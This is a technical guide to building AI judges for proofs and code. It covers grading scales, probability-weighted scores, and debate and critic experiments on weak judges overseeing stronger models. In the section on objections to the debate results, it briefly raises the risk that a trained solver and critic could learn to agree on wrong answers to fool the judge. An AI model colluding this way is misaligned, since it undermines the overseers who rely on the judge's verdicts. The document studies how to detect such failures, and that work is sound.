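| Score | What the proof contains |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | No errors, and a proof of everything that is not common knowledge |
| 0.9 | One small oversight, such as an unexplained fact or a missing edge case |
| 0.75 | One small error that does not affect the rest of the proof |
| 0.5 | Several small mistakes, or a medium-sized one that affects later steps |
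| 0.25 | Small mistakes throughout, or a large early one that invalidates the rest |
| 0 | A completely wrong proof, no proof, or a proof of something else |

The pass mark is 0.9, so a proof passes if its only flaw is failing to explain a fact, but fails if it makes a logical error. This distinction is hard to apply consistently. The rubric reserves 0.75 for a single isolated slip, but Gonzalez and colleagues, in discussing their results, describe proofs at that level as having "a few subtle, fatal logical gaps".

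### Marking the divisibility proof

Two graders can follow the same definitions and still disagree about the divisibility proof. Line 3 correctly states that (n−1)(n+1) is divisible by 8, but this does not follow from both factors being even alone. A lenient grader might see a true fact with an incomplete explanation, while a strict one might see an invalid inference at the proof's only difficult step.

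| Scale | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 0.5 | 0 |
| QEDBench | 0.9 (pass) | 0.75 (fail) |
| Olympiad 0–7 | 6 | 2 |

The judge must decide whether the missing explanation is a detail or a severe omission on the three-level scale, or whether line 3 is an oversight or an error on QEDBench's scale. The two scores are only 0.15 apart, but one passes and the other fails.

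The widest gap is on the 0–7 scale, which has the most detailed definitions. Moshkov and colleagues tell the judge to reserve at least 4 of the 7 points for the main idea and critical steps. A solution that establishes only routine parts can earn at most 2. A judge who considers the factor of 8 the critical step and the other lines routine will therefore give at most 2. Another judge may think the missing sentence is routine and give 6. Moshkov and colleagues also tell the judge that a true conclusion does not validate a flawed derivation, which rules out 7 but still allows either 6 or 2.

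Models and human graders disagree about severity in practice too. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compares a model's grades with those of graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants. The two groups of assistants agreed on the quality of 86.7% of solutions, but the model agreed with the graduate assistants on only 67.3%. Disagreements between assistants often arose because one had missed an error. The model often found the same mistake as the assistants but gave a lower grade for it, probably because the line between "major" and "minor" is partly a matter of judgment.

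A note about the specific problem can fix this, but more levels will not. One QEDBench graph problem gives a condition that applies only to sets of exactly n/2 vertices, and some solvers apply it directly to larger sets. The rubric gives 0.9 if the rest of the proof shows that the solver knew how to justify that step, and 0.75 if the solver seems to think the condition covers larger sets. A similar note for the divisibility problem could give line 3 a score of 0.75 unless the solver explains where the extra factor of 2 comes from.

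### Does the numerical range matter?

Plain ratings leave more to the judge's discretion, because their levels often have no detailed definitions. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the range of numbers alone makes a difference. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, covered sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and open-ended chat answers.

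They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the items:

ICC = V(items) / [V(items) + V(raters) + V(error)]

V(raters) is the variance from one rater marking consistently higher than another, and V(error) is the remaining variance. The ICC is 1 when the marks match perfectly. Suppose experts mark three answers 1, 2 and 3, and a model marks them 2, 3 and 4. The ordinary correlation is 1 because the marks rise together, but the ICC is only 0.67 because the model is always a point too high.

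| Range | ICC, average human mark against average model mark | Average difference, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10, but this does not show that fewer levels are better. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so a 0–5 rating could be as fine as a 0–100 one. The 0–100 scale also came within 0.013 of 0–5, a gap that could easily be chance with only 150 items. The best range also varied by task, with 0–100 best for sentence similarity and 0–10 best for chat answers.

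The study provides little evidence about proofs, because none of its tasks involved checking a chain of reasoning and all six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, ran without extended reasoning. Li and colleagues noticed that the worst disagreements tended to occur when the right mark depended on a few specific details, such as a single factual claim. Marks for proofs often depend on such details, since one wrong step can invalidate an otherwise good argument, so agreement on proofs could be worse on any of the three ranges. The results justify testing a scale before using it, but not replacing a well-defined 0–7 scale with a 0–5 one.

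Newer models are also sensitive to the scale. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. The scales varied in the number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), whether they included negative numbers, and whether they allowed decimals. After all scores were converted to a 0–1 range, changing one of these features moved a score by about 0.10 on average and moved about 20% of texts into a different third of the scale. Adding a detailed rubric made almost no difference.

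Toxicity scores were the most sensitive, with 29% to 40% of texts changing category. Unlike sentiment, which runs between two opposites, toxicity and proof quality run from none to a lot. For such quantities, Jo and colleagues recommend a scale without negative numbers, which is a reason not to score proofs from −1 to 1. Their results also suggest that a team should not convert a pass mark from one scale to another by arithmetic. A judge that works well with a pass mark of 6 out of 7 may not work as well with 0.86 on a 0–1 scale.

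### Why exact agreement favours short scales

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose a 5-point scale for *PersistBench*, a benchmark of how chatbots misuse stored facts about their users. They first had three models judge 30 samples on scales with 5 to 10 points. All three models gave the same score 40.0% of the time on the 5-point scale and 13.3% on the 10-point scale.

Much of that drop would happen even if the judges were equally good on both scales. Three judges who picked scores at random would all agree 4% of the time with five levels, but only 1% of the time with ten. The same effect applies to real judges. If you merge 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on in any set of 10-point scores, exact agreement can only rise or stay the same, even though the judges' opinions have not changed.

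Agreement within broader bands is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the gap was much smaller: 70.0% against 63.3%, a difference of two samples out of 30. The 7-point scale reached 66.7%, so the test would give little reason to avoid a 0–7 scale for proofs even if the tasks had been the same.

A team comparing scales should measure each one against expert labels, for example by how often the judge scores a correct proof higher than a wrong one. High agreement between judges can also mean that they make the same mistakes.

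### When scores bunch together

Judges may also use only a small part of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate chatbot answers one at a time, with no reference answer. The answers came from pairs in which one was known to be preferred. On the 1–10 scale, two of the judges gave even the less preferred answers an average of 7 to 8. Girrbach and colleagues say this happens because most answers look good when a judge has nothing to compare them with.

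Bunching causes ties. On the 1–5 scale, Llama 3 70B scored the better answer higher in 50.1% of pairs, tied the two in 42.5% and got the order wrong in 7.4%. On the 1–10 scale, ties fell to 27.1%, while correct orderings rose to 61.2% and wrong ones to 11.7%. So the longer scale added information, along with some noise. Scores also varied when judges rated the same answer ten times. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time.

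One remedy is to look at how likely the model was to give each score. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its stated score is just one draw from these. A probability-weighted score is the average of the possible scores *s*, weighted by their probabilities *p(s)*:

score = Σ s · p(s)

Suppose a judge assigns one proof a probability of 0.5 for a score of 7, 0.3 for 6 and 0.2 for 5. It assigns another proof 0.9 for 7 and 0.1 for 6. The most likely score is 7 for both proofs, but their weighted scores differ, at 6.3 and 6.9.

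Girrbach and colleagues compared the two methods on ten benchmarks of paired answers, breaking ties at random. The table gives the average share of pairs that each judge ordered correctly.

| Judge | Stated 1–10 score | Probability-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 66% | 0% |

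The method helped three judges and hurt two. It failed with Prometheus because the model did not follow the instruction to output only a score, and with Qwen3 14B because the model's probabilities were poorly calibrated. For the other three, it mainly separated answers that would otherwise tie, and the scores correlated with reference ratings about as well as before.

Another option is to ask the judge whether the answer is good and use its probability of "yes" as the score. This ranked pairs of answers about as well as stated scores did, but most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which made them less useful for rating individual answers. Llama 3.3 70B's correlation with reference ratings fell from 0.61 to 0.53.

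Probability weighting may help less with proofs. Girrbach and colleagues read the probabilities immediately after the prompt, whereas a proof judge usually writes a long analysis first. By the end, the analysis probably favors one score, leaving little probability on the others. Some commercial providers also do not reveal token probabilities. Running the judge several times and averaging its scores avoids both problems, though it takes more compute. Averaging also gives finer scores than a single verdict, since sixteen verdicts on the three-level scale have 33 possible averages.

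Neither method corrects a judge that is consistently too generous. In *RefGrader* (2025), a model marking olympiad proofs from 0 to 7 gave too many points to proofs worth 0 to 4. A cut-off at 5 still separated correct from incorrect proofs well. This judge's scores were therefore more reliable for deciding pass or fail than for giving partial credit.

### Direct scores and scores built from faults

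A judge can state a score directly, or a fixed rule can calculate one from the faults that remain after checking. Nie and colleagues' three kinds of objection fit the three-level scale. A proof with no real objections gets 1, one with only minor objections gets 0.5, and one with any substantial objection gets 0. In the divisibility example, the false objection about n = 1 is discarded, so the score depends only on whether the fault in line 3 is minor or substantial. People may still disagree about that, but they can see which decision to check.

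The same rule works badly for partial credit. A solution that stops after the setup has only one fault, the missing proof, while a nearly complete solution may have several small ones. Moshkov and colleagues therefore have the 0–7 judge first use only the problem statement to decide what a complete solution must establish, then check which of those parts the solution proves. For each fault, the judge must state where it occurs, what fails, what depends on it and the smallest repair.

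*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, also builds a 0–7 score from parts. Its marking schemes list checkpoints that earn points, items that earn nothing, and deductions. The judge must follow the scheme, but must give priority to whether the reasoning is valid and allow for other approaches. This protects correct proofs that take an unexpected route, but it also gives the judge some freedom to depart from the scheme.

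There is little direct evidence that calculating the score from faults makes it more accurate. In Jo and colleagues' rubric condition, models scored each aspect of a text before giving an overall score, and this did not make them less sensitive to the scale. But the models still judged the overall score themselves instead of deriving it by a fixed rule. For now, the best argument for such a rule is that it stops a judge from naming a fatal flaw and still giving a passing score.

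### Which scale suits which use

If the check must pick the best of several proofs, a 0–7 scale with a marking scheme is a good choice. Ma and colleagues tested judges on choosing among proofs of the same problem. With 16 proofs to choose from, the picks of ProofGrader, which uses such a scale, had an average expert mark of 4.14. Judges that only said "correct" or "incorrect" did much worse, because they could not rank proofs that received the same verdict.

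Moshkov and colleagues use different scales at different stages. During the search for a proof, judges give scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, along with critiques that the solver uses to revise its work. To choose the final proof, three models each score every remaining proof 16 times on a scale from 0 to 7, and the system submits the one with the highest average.

The three-level scale also suits training. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that a pass-or-fail reward would miss signs of partial understanding. But the middle level is risky because it rewards the solver for proofs with gaps. A team using it should define "minor" narrowly and withhold the 0.5 from proofs that skip the main difficulty.

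Benchmarks that give partial credit need the 0–7 scale or a similar one, but they should also report how many proofs are fully correct. On QEDBench's analysis problems, models often averaged around 0.88, but fewer of their proofs passed than that average suggests because many scored 0.75.

When a judge screens proofs to decide which ones an expert should read, its output can be pass or fail. The judge should still record a finer score, such as the average of several three-level verdicts, so that the team can later move the pass mark to change the balance between false acceptances and false rejections.

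Changing the scale is unlikely to cure a judge's leniency. Gonzalez and colleagues switched their judges to strict pass/fail prompts and saw the same leniency. When Moshkov and colleagues entered a system in the 2026 IMO, judges using a three-level scale estimated its score at about 32 points, and a separate group of models marking from 0 to 7 reached about the same total. The official score was 30, and both groups were too generous on the same two problems.

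## Finding out whether a critic will help the judge

Changing the scale rarely makes a lenient judge stricter. A critic might, because it gives the judge a specific fault to examine. But a critic also takes extra compute and can lead the judge to abandon a correct verdict. In published experiments, critics helped some judges a great deal and others not at all. A team can run a small pilot to find out whether a critic will help its judge before building the full check.

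### Early experiments with critics

The first critics assisted people. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) trained models to find flaws in short summaries. One summary gave the setting of a story about a king as a medieval kingdom, and the model objected that the story was set in a video game. People who could see such critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, and 50% more of the flaws that writers had planted in deliberately misleading summaries. The experiment did not measure how often a critique led someone to reject a good summary. The models also seemed able to detect flaws that their critiques left out, so a critic's overall verdict can be more accurate than its list of objections.

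*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI, tested critics on computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the trained critic's reviews to human reviews in 63% of cases, and the critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The critic also invented bugs, which could mislead a reviewer who would otherwise have been right. Reviewers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

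*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested full debates with human and model judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Two models that could read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a program checked whether their quotations were genuine. Model judges chose the right answer 48% of the time unaided, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. For human judges, the figures were 60%, 78% and 88%.

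These are large gains, but much of the benefit came from the quotations. Model judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, and more accurate when they removed the arguments and kept the quotations. A model judge that could read the story got 92.5% right, against 76% for model judges after debate. The debaters were mainly passing on information that the judge lacked, whereas a judge grading a proof already has the whole proof.

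Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested what happens when the judge can see everything. This Google DeepMind team used nine sets of two-option questions, with 128 questions from each. Three sets hid an article from the judge, as in the story experiment, and debate again beat the unaided judge for all but the weakest judge model. The other six hid nothing. On the five of those that used only text, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters, the results depended on the judge:

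| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Debate still beat consultancy on these questions, but consultancy was a weak baseline. Both teams made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted the consultant would score 50%. Kenton and colleagues also tested consultants that could choose which answer to defend. Judges then tended to agree with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

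When the judge has the same information as the debaters, an opposing debater can help only by reasoning better than the judge, and the judge has to recognise the better reasoning. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that the strongest judge had got wrong. The judge's logical errors caused 11 of the 12 failures, and the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw. They suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions directly, not to judge arguments.

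### The 2026 experiment on code and logic

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested a set-up much closer to a critic-and-judge check. A strong model wrote an answer, and the same model, acting as critic, decided whether to agree with it. A weaker model from the same family then judged the answer. Nothing was hidden from the judge. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. The researchers scored programs with hidden tests and puzzle answers by exact match with the correct grid.

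This consultancy was a fairer comparison than the earlier ones because the solver defended an answer it had chosen itself. The table gives the change in macro-F1 in points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column compares a judge that saw the critic's opening statement with a judge that saw only the answer.

| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy | Critique minus answer alone |
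|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | +18.5 (14.6 to 22.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | +17.7 (7.4 to 27.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | +14.0 (3.6 to 24.0) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | −1.6 (−3.9 to 0.8) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | +2.3 (−1.0 to 5.7) |

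Debate clearly helped three pairings. The first pairing's gain over consultancy fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, and Elasky and colleagues treat that figure as the more reliable estimate. For the last two pairings, the data rule out a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement.

Most of the improvement over consultancy came from fewer false acceptances. The next table gives false acceptances and then false rejections, each as a percentage of all answers.

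| Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

About 26% of the answers judged by Qwen3.5-35B were wrong, which implies that it passed about 61% of the wrong answers after consultancy. Debate was a big improvement, but the model still passed about 33% of them.

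The results look different when debate is compared with the judge alone, which is the comparison a team needs when deciding whether to add a critic. With no argument to read, Opus 4.5 rejected many correct answers to puzzles it could not solve itself. Debate almost eliminated those false rejections but raised false acceptances slightly, from 16.0% to 18.5%. That would be a good tradeoff for a screening project that must not lose correct results, but it could be a bad one in training, where false acceptances do the most harm.

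### A better critic, and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge alone at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's objections instead of just summarising them.

Whether a critic helps depends on how it compares with the judge, not just on whether checking is easier than solving. In all five pairings, the strong model was better at recognising correct answers than at producing them, yet debate had no effect in two of them.

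To see whether judges checked objections, the team had Claude Opus read a sample of verdicts and count those in which the judge had done some work of its own, such as tracing the code, building a counterexample or deriving the rule again. The table shows how often this happened among correct verdicts. Each range covers two formats. The critics' macro-F1 scores follow from the paper's error counts. The lone judges' scores come from the same team's longer account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, updated in June).

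| Judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Lone judge's macro-F1 | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The three judges that benefited had much better critics and kept checking. The other two had critics no better than themselves and checked far less once they were given a critique.

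One programming problem asked for a tree of n nodes with a given sum of subtree sizes. That sum can never be below 2n − 1, but the program being judged rejected only sums below n. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, retraced the sample inputs and passed the program. After the critic mentioned the true minimum, the judge tried a three-node tree, whose sum must be at least 5, and found that the program would accept a smaller sum.

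In the other problem, the program printed 4 instead of 1 for n = 0. The critic pointed out this case but misstated the program's output. The gpt-oss-20B judge replied with a table that wrongly listed a special rule for n = 0 in the code, and it passed the program with 99% confidence.

### Do judges check the critic or copy it?

The judges that benefited look worse in the June account, which reports their recall separately for cases where the critic was right and cases where it was wrong.

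| Judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Recall fell most for Qwen3.5-35B, the judge that supposedly checked nearly everything. Elasky and colleagues conclude that judges are probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, even though the prompt told them to verify the answer for themselves.

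The high checking rates do not contradict this, because they cover only correct verdicts, and a judge can trace some code and still adopt the critic's conclusion. Claude Opus also did all the reading, and no human checked its labels. But critics tend to go wrong on harder problems, where the judge might have failed anyway. Separating the two explanations would require the judge's results on the same answers without the critic, which the account does not include.

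The evidence for needing a better critic is stronger than the evidence for needing a judge that checks the critic's claims. A judge that just copied a better critic would also improve, and in the three successful pairings the judge's score was within about three points of the critic's. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had nothing better to offer, which is enough to explain the result whatever the judge did. Because both conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, we can't tell from them how much each condition matters. The best evidence that a judge can fail to use a good objection comes from individual transcripts, such as the n = 0 case and the logic debates that Kenton and colleagues read.

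Asking a weak judge to reason before answering does not always help. When Kenton and colleagues asked judges to do this, accuracy stayed the same or fell. They suggest that weak judges ignored the debaters' better reasoning in favour of their own.

### The mathematics results

The June account added competition mathematics, with 721 to 745 problems for each of three pairings. Its summary says debate helped on "five of eight pairings" and had no effect on "the other two", which leaves one unaccounted for. In the balanced-accuracy results, debate's gain over consultancy was statistically significant for five pairings (both logic pairings, two of the three mathematics pairings and one of the three code pairings) and not significant for the other three.

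The table gives macro-F1 for mathematics in three formats. The last column gives the gain in balanced accuracy, in points, from consultancy to debate, with its 95% interval.

| Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +6.3 (3.2 to 9.5) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +5.8 (2.6 to 9.2) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +2.3 (−0.8 to 5.2) |

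For gpt-oss-20B, debate beat consultancy but did no better than showing the judge only the answer. The solver's defence of its answer had made the judge worse, and the critic only reversed that effect. Only Qwen3.5-35B scored higher with debate than with the answer alone. A team that compared debate only with consultancy would therefore have counted two successes instead of one.

These problems also test final answers rather than proofs, which is why Elasky and colleagues had left mathematics out of the May paper. In one trial debate about a sequence inequality, the solver's final answer was right, but the critic approved the main step without checking it. A benchmark that scores only final answers would count this as a success for the critic, though a proof grader should count it as a failure.

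### Two objections to the results

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections in the comments on the account. One was that macro-F1 might favour debate even if debate did not help, because consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often and macro-F1 penalises a judge that leans towards one verdict. Suppose half the answers are correct and two judges guess at random. A judge that says "correct" half the time gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, and one that says it 90% of the time gets about 0.40, although the two are equally accurate.

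To check whether acceptance rates explained the gains, Elasky and colleagues calculated what random judges would score if they accepted answers as often as the real ones did. With Qwen3.5-35B on code, the real judges accepted 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges accepting at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, so the difference in acceptance rates explains about 1 point of a 14-point gain. The team also reported balanced accuracy and Youden's J, which random judges cannot raise by accepting more or fewer answers, and all five significant gains held up on both.

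This answers the objection for code and logic, where balanced accuracy rose about as much as macro-F1, but only partly for mathematics. Debate still helped in mathematics, but macro-F1 made the gain look much larger than the other measures did. Qwen3.5-35B gained 15.5 points in macro-F1, 6.3 in balanced accuracy and 2.5 in plain accuracy.

The commenter also argued that a critic free to agree is not an adversary, and that the system is "a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format is collaborative. They plan to train models both in that format and in one where one side's win is the other's loss. A scaffolded grader may be exactly what someone needs for grading finished solutions. The objection matters more in training, where a solver and critic might learn to agree on answers that fool the judge. The planned reward scheme is meant to discourage this by penalising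 both when they agree on a wrong answer, but the published experiments involved no training.

### Try a better judge and a different prompt first

If a critic can choose sides and the judge ends up about as accurate as the critic, the team could use the critic's model as the judge instead. Elasky and colleagues tested something close to this on the code problems by replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model that had served as solver and critic. They also tried a simpler judge prompt. The scores are macro-F1.

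| Judge and prompt | Answer alone | With the critic's opening | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.661 | 0.846 | +0.185 |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.746 | 0.847 | +0.101 |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.801 | 0.847 | +0.046 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.788 | 0.846 | +0.057 |

The score was about 0.85 with a critic, whichever judge or prompt was used, but it depended heavily on both when there was no critic. Without a critic, switching to the larger judge raised the score about three quarters as much as adding the critic had, and changing the prompt raised it almost half as much. The critic still improved the larger judge's score by about 5 points, even though the critic and that judge were the same model, so the benefit of a separate critique didn't come only from the critic being more capable than the judge.

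The original prompt told the judge to distrust the solver's defence and work through an example itself, which sometimes led the judge to invent faults. In one case, the solver and critic both correctly considered a program sound, but the judge rejected it for a bug that a line of the code already prevented. The simpler prompt did not always help, however. It lowered gpt-oss-20B's score on answers alone from 0.792 to 0.723. Formatting may explain part of the drop, since that judge also produced more unreadable verdicts.

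The critic's gains could also come from the extra computation. To test this on code, Elasky and colleagues ran a second solver that wrote and defended its own answer. Macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pairing, which was not significant (p = 0.24), and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one (p = 0.003). So more one-sided argument did not match the critic's gain on the larger pairing, and it made the weaker judge worse. Elasky and colleagues call these results preliminary and did not run this test on the logic puzzles.

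The token counts support the same conclusion. On the larger Qwen pairing, a judge with one critique gave much better verdicts than a consultancy and used fewer tokens per problem (about 30,600 versus 38,000). But neither comparison includes the most obvious alternative, running the lone judge more than once and combining its verdicts. The lone judge used 21,100 tokens, so adding one critique raised the total by about 45%, and for the Opus pairing it more than doubled it. A team should test repeated runs of the lone judge before adding a critic.

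### A pilot test

The pilot can reuse the expert-marked solutions from the baseline test of the judge. For each solution, the team collects four results:

1. the judge's verdict on the solution alone;
2. the critic's own verdict, correct or incorrect, along with its objections;
3. the judge's verdict after reading the critic's objections;
4. the combined verdict of several runs of the judge alone, at about the same cost as the third result.

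The critic should not see the judge's verdict, and in the third run the judge should not see its earlier verdict. Every run has to use the same solution, because a new one would add differences unrelated to the critic.

Comparing the first two results, ideally by balanced accuracy, shows whether the critic is better than the judge. In the five main pairings of the May experiment, critics that led the judge by 12 or more macro-F1 points helped, and critics that were level or behind did not. In the rerun with the 122B judge, the critic's lead fell between these, at about 5 to 7 points depending on the prompt, and its opening statement added 5 to 6 points. But that is one model on one task, so when the lead is small, the pilot's direct comparison of the first and third results is needed to tell whether the critic helps.

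The next step is to see what the judge does when it and the critic disagree. Let A be the number of solutions where the judge alone was wrong and the critic was right, and B the number where the judge was right and the critic was wrong. Let *r* be the share of A that the judge corrects after reading the critic, and *h* the share of B that it now gets wrong. If the judge keeps its verdict whenever the two agree, then

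change in correct verdicts = *r*A − *h*B.

Suppose there are 200 solutions. The judge alone is right about 150 and the critic about 170. They are both right about 135, which makes A 35 and B 15. Three judges with the same accuracy to begin with could then end up with very different results:

| What the judge does | *r* | *h* | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the critic | 0% | 0% | 150 |
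| Copies the critic | 100% | 100% | 170 |
| Checks the objections | 80% | 20% | 175 |

The copying judge improves by 20 verdicts, but the team could get the same result by dropping the judge and using the critic's verdicts. Only the judge that checks does better than both models on their own. The team can't see this difference from overall accuracy unless it also records the critic's verdicts. Reading some of the judge's explanations also helps. Elasky and colleagues sampled about 20 verdicts on code from each of four groups: correct acceptances, correct rejections, false acceptances and false rejections.

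A pilot of 200 solutions can reliably detect only large gains, of about 7 to 10 points. This estimate assumes variation similar to that in Elasky and colleagues' study, which used 976 problems and could reliably detect gains of about 3.3 points on one unsuccessful pairing and 4.6 on the other. The estimates of *r* and *h* are even less certain, because they depend on the few solutions where the two models disagree. A team with more expert time can have the models grade extra solutions and ask experts to mark only the disagreements. These extra disagreements should count towards *r* and *h* but not towards the overall error rates, because they are harder than average.

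Bad labels can invalidate the result. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and colleagues on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, debate seemed to raise the false acceptance rate from 30% to 90%. They traced the rise to faulty tests and unclear instructions, and a review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a range of dates that included both ends, but its test required one date too few, so programs that followed the instructions failed.

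The final choice depends on which errors matter most. For training, the critic should lower false acceptances, and for screening it must not push false rejections above the team's limit. If the critic's own verdicts are as good as the judge's after reading the critique, using the critic alone is simpler. If repeated runs of the judge without a critic do as well, the team does not need a critic. If the critic is clearly better but the judge ignores it, a different judge or prompt is worth trying before dropping the critic. The team should repeat the pilot after changing either model or the judge's prompt, since a new prompt alone cut the critic's benefit on code from 18.5 points to 10.1.

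## Writing the critic's instructions

The writer of a critic's instructions must decide whether the critic may report that it found no errors, how many errors it should report, how much of the solution it should read, and what evidence it must include. These choices matter most when the solution is correct, because the obvious instruction, "find the errors in this proof", implies that there are some.

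### Why "find the errors" produces false objections

Suppose the solver has fixed line 3 of the divisibility proof, leaving no errors. A critic told to find the errors can't say there are none without disobeying, so it will probably look for anything unusual. It may then raise the false objection about n = 1, where n³ − n is 0, because zero often causes trouble in proofs.

Recchia and colleagues used this effect on purpose. They needed arguments against Python programs, including programs that worked, so they told GPT-4 to explain how the code tried to solve the problem and "point out the bug". When that didn't produce an argument, they asked what a manipulative programmer would say. Telling a critic to "find the errors" is much like telling it to "point out the bug".

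Some models report too many faults even when the question is neutral. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether the latest step of a mathematical solution was correct, using equal numbers of correct and wrong steps. Qwen2.5-7B caught 81.6% of the wrong steps but recognised only 24.1% of the correct ones. GPT-4o was more balanced, at 66.6% and 70.3%.

The instructions should therefore give the critic an explicit way to report no fault. *FAPO* (2025), which describes a training method for reasoning models, uses a prompt that requests the number of the earliest faulty paragraph, or −1 if there is none. The critics that helped judges in the previous section could also agree with the solver. However, a critic may agree without checking. One remedy is to require it to name the hardest step and explain why that step holds before it approves a solution. For the divisibility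 proof, it would have to explain the factor of 8.

Making a model more critical can improve error detection without causing many more false alarms. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers shifted models' internal activations towards critique while the models looked for a wrong step. Error detection on one benchmark improved by 5%, and accuracy on correct solutions fell only slightly, though Qwen3-4B sometimes misread correct reasoning as wrong. A harshly worded prompt might not have the same effect as changing the activations directly.

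Forcing the critic to attack can still make sense when an expert will check every objection and missing a fault would do serious harm. In other cases, a team can test for false alarms with a method that *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, recommends to people who write its grammar questions. The method is to correct the known error and run the model again. If the model still reports an error, that report is a false alarm. A critic that objects to line 3 both before and after the missing reason is added is not responding to the gap.

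### Asking for explanations and fixes

Asking a critic to explain each fault and propose a repair seems sensible. Jin and Chen (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models judged whether each program met its written requirement, without running it. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for both, plus corrected code if the answer was no. The table gives results for HumanEval, one of their three benchmarks.

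| Reviewer | False rejection: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | False acceptance: verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
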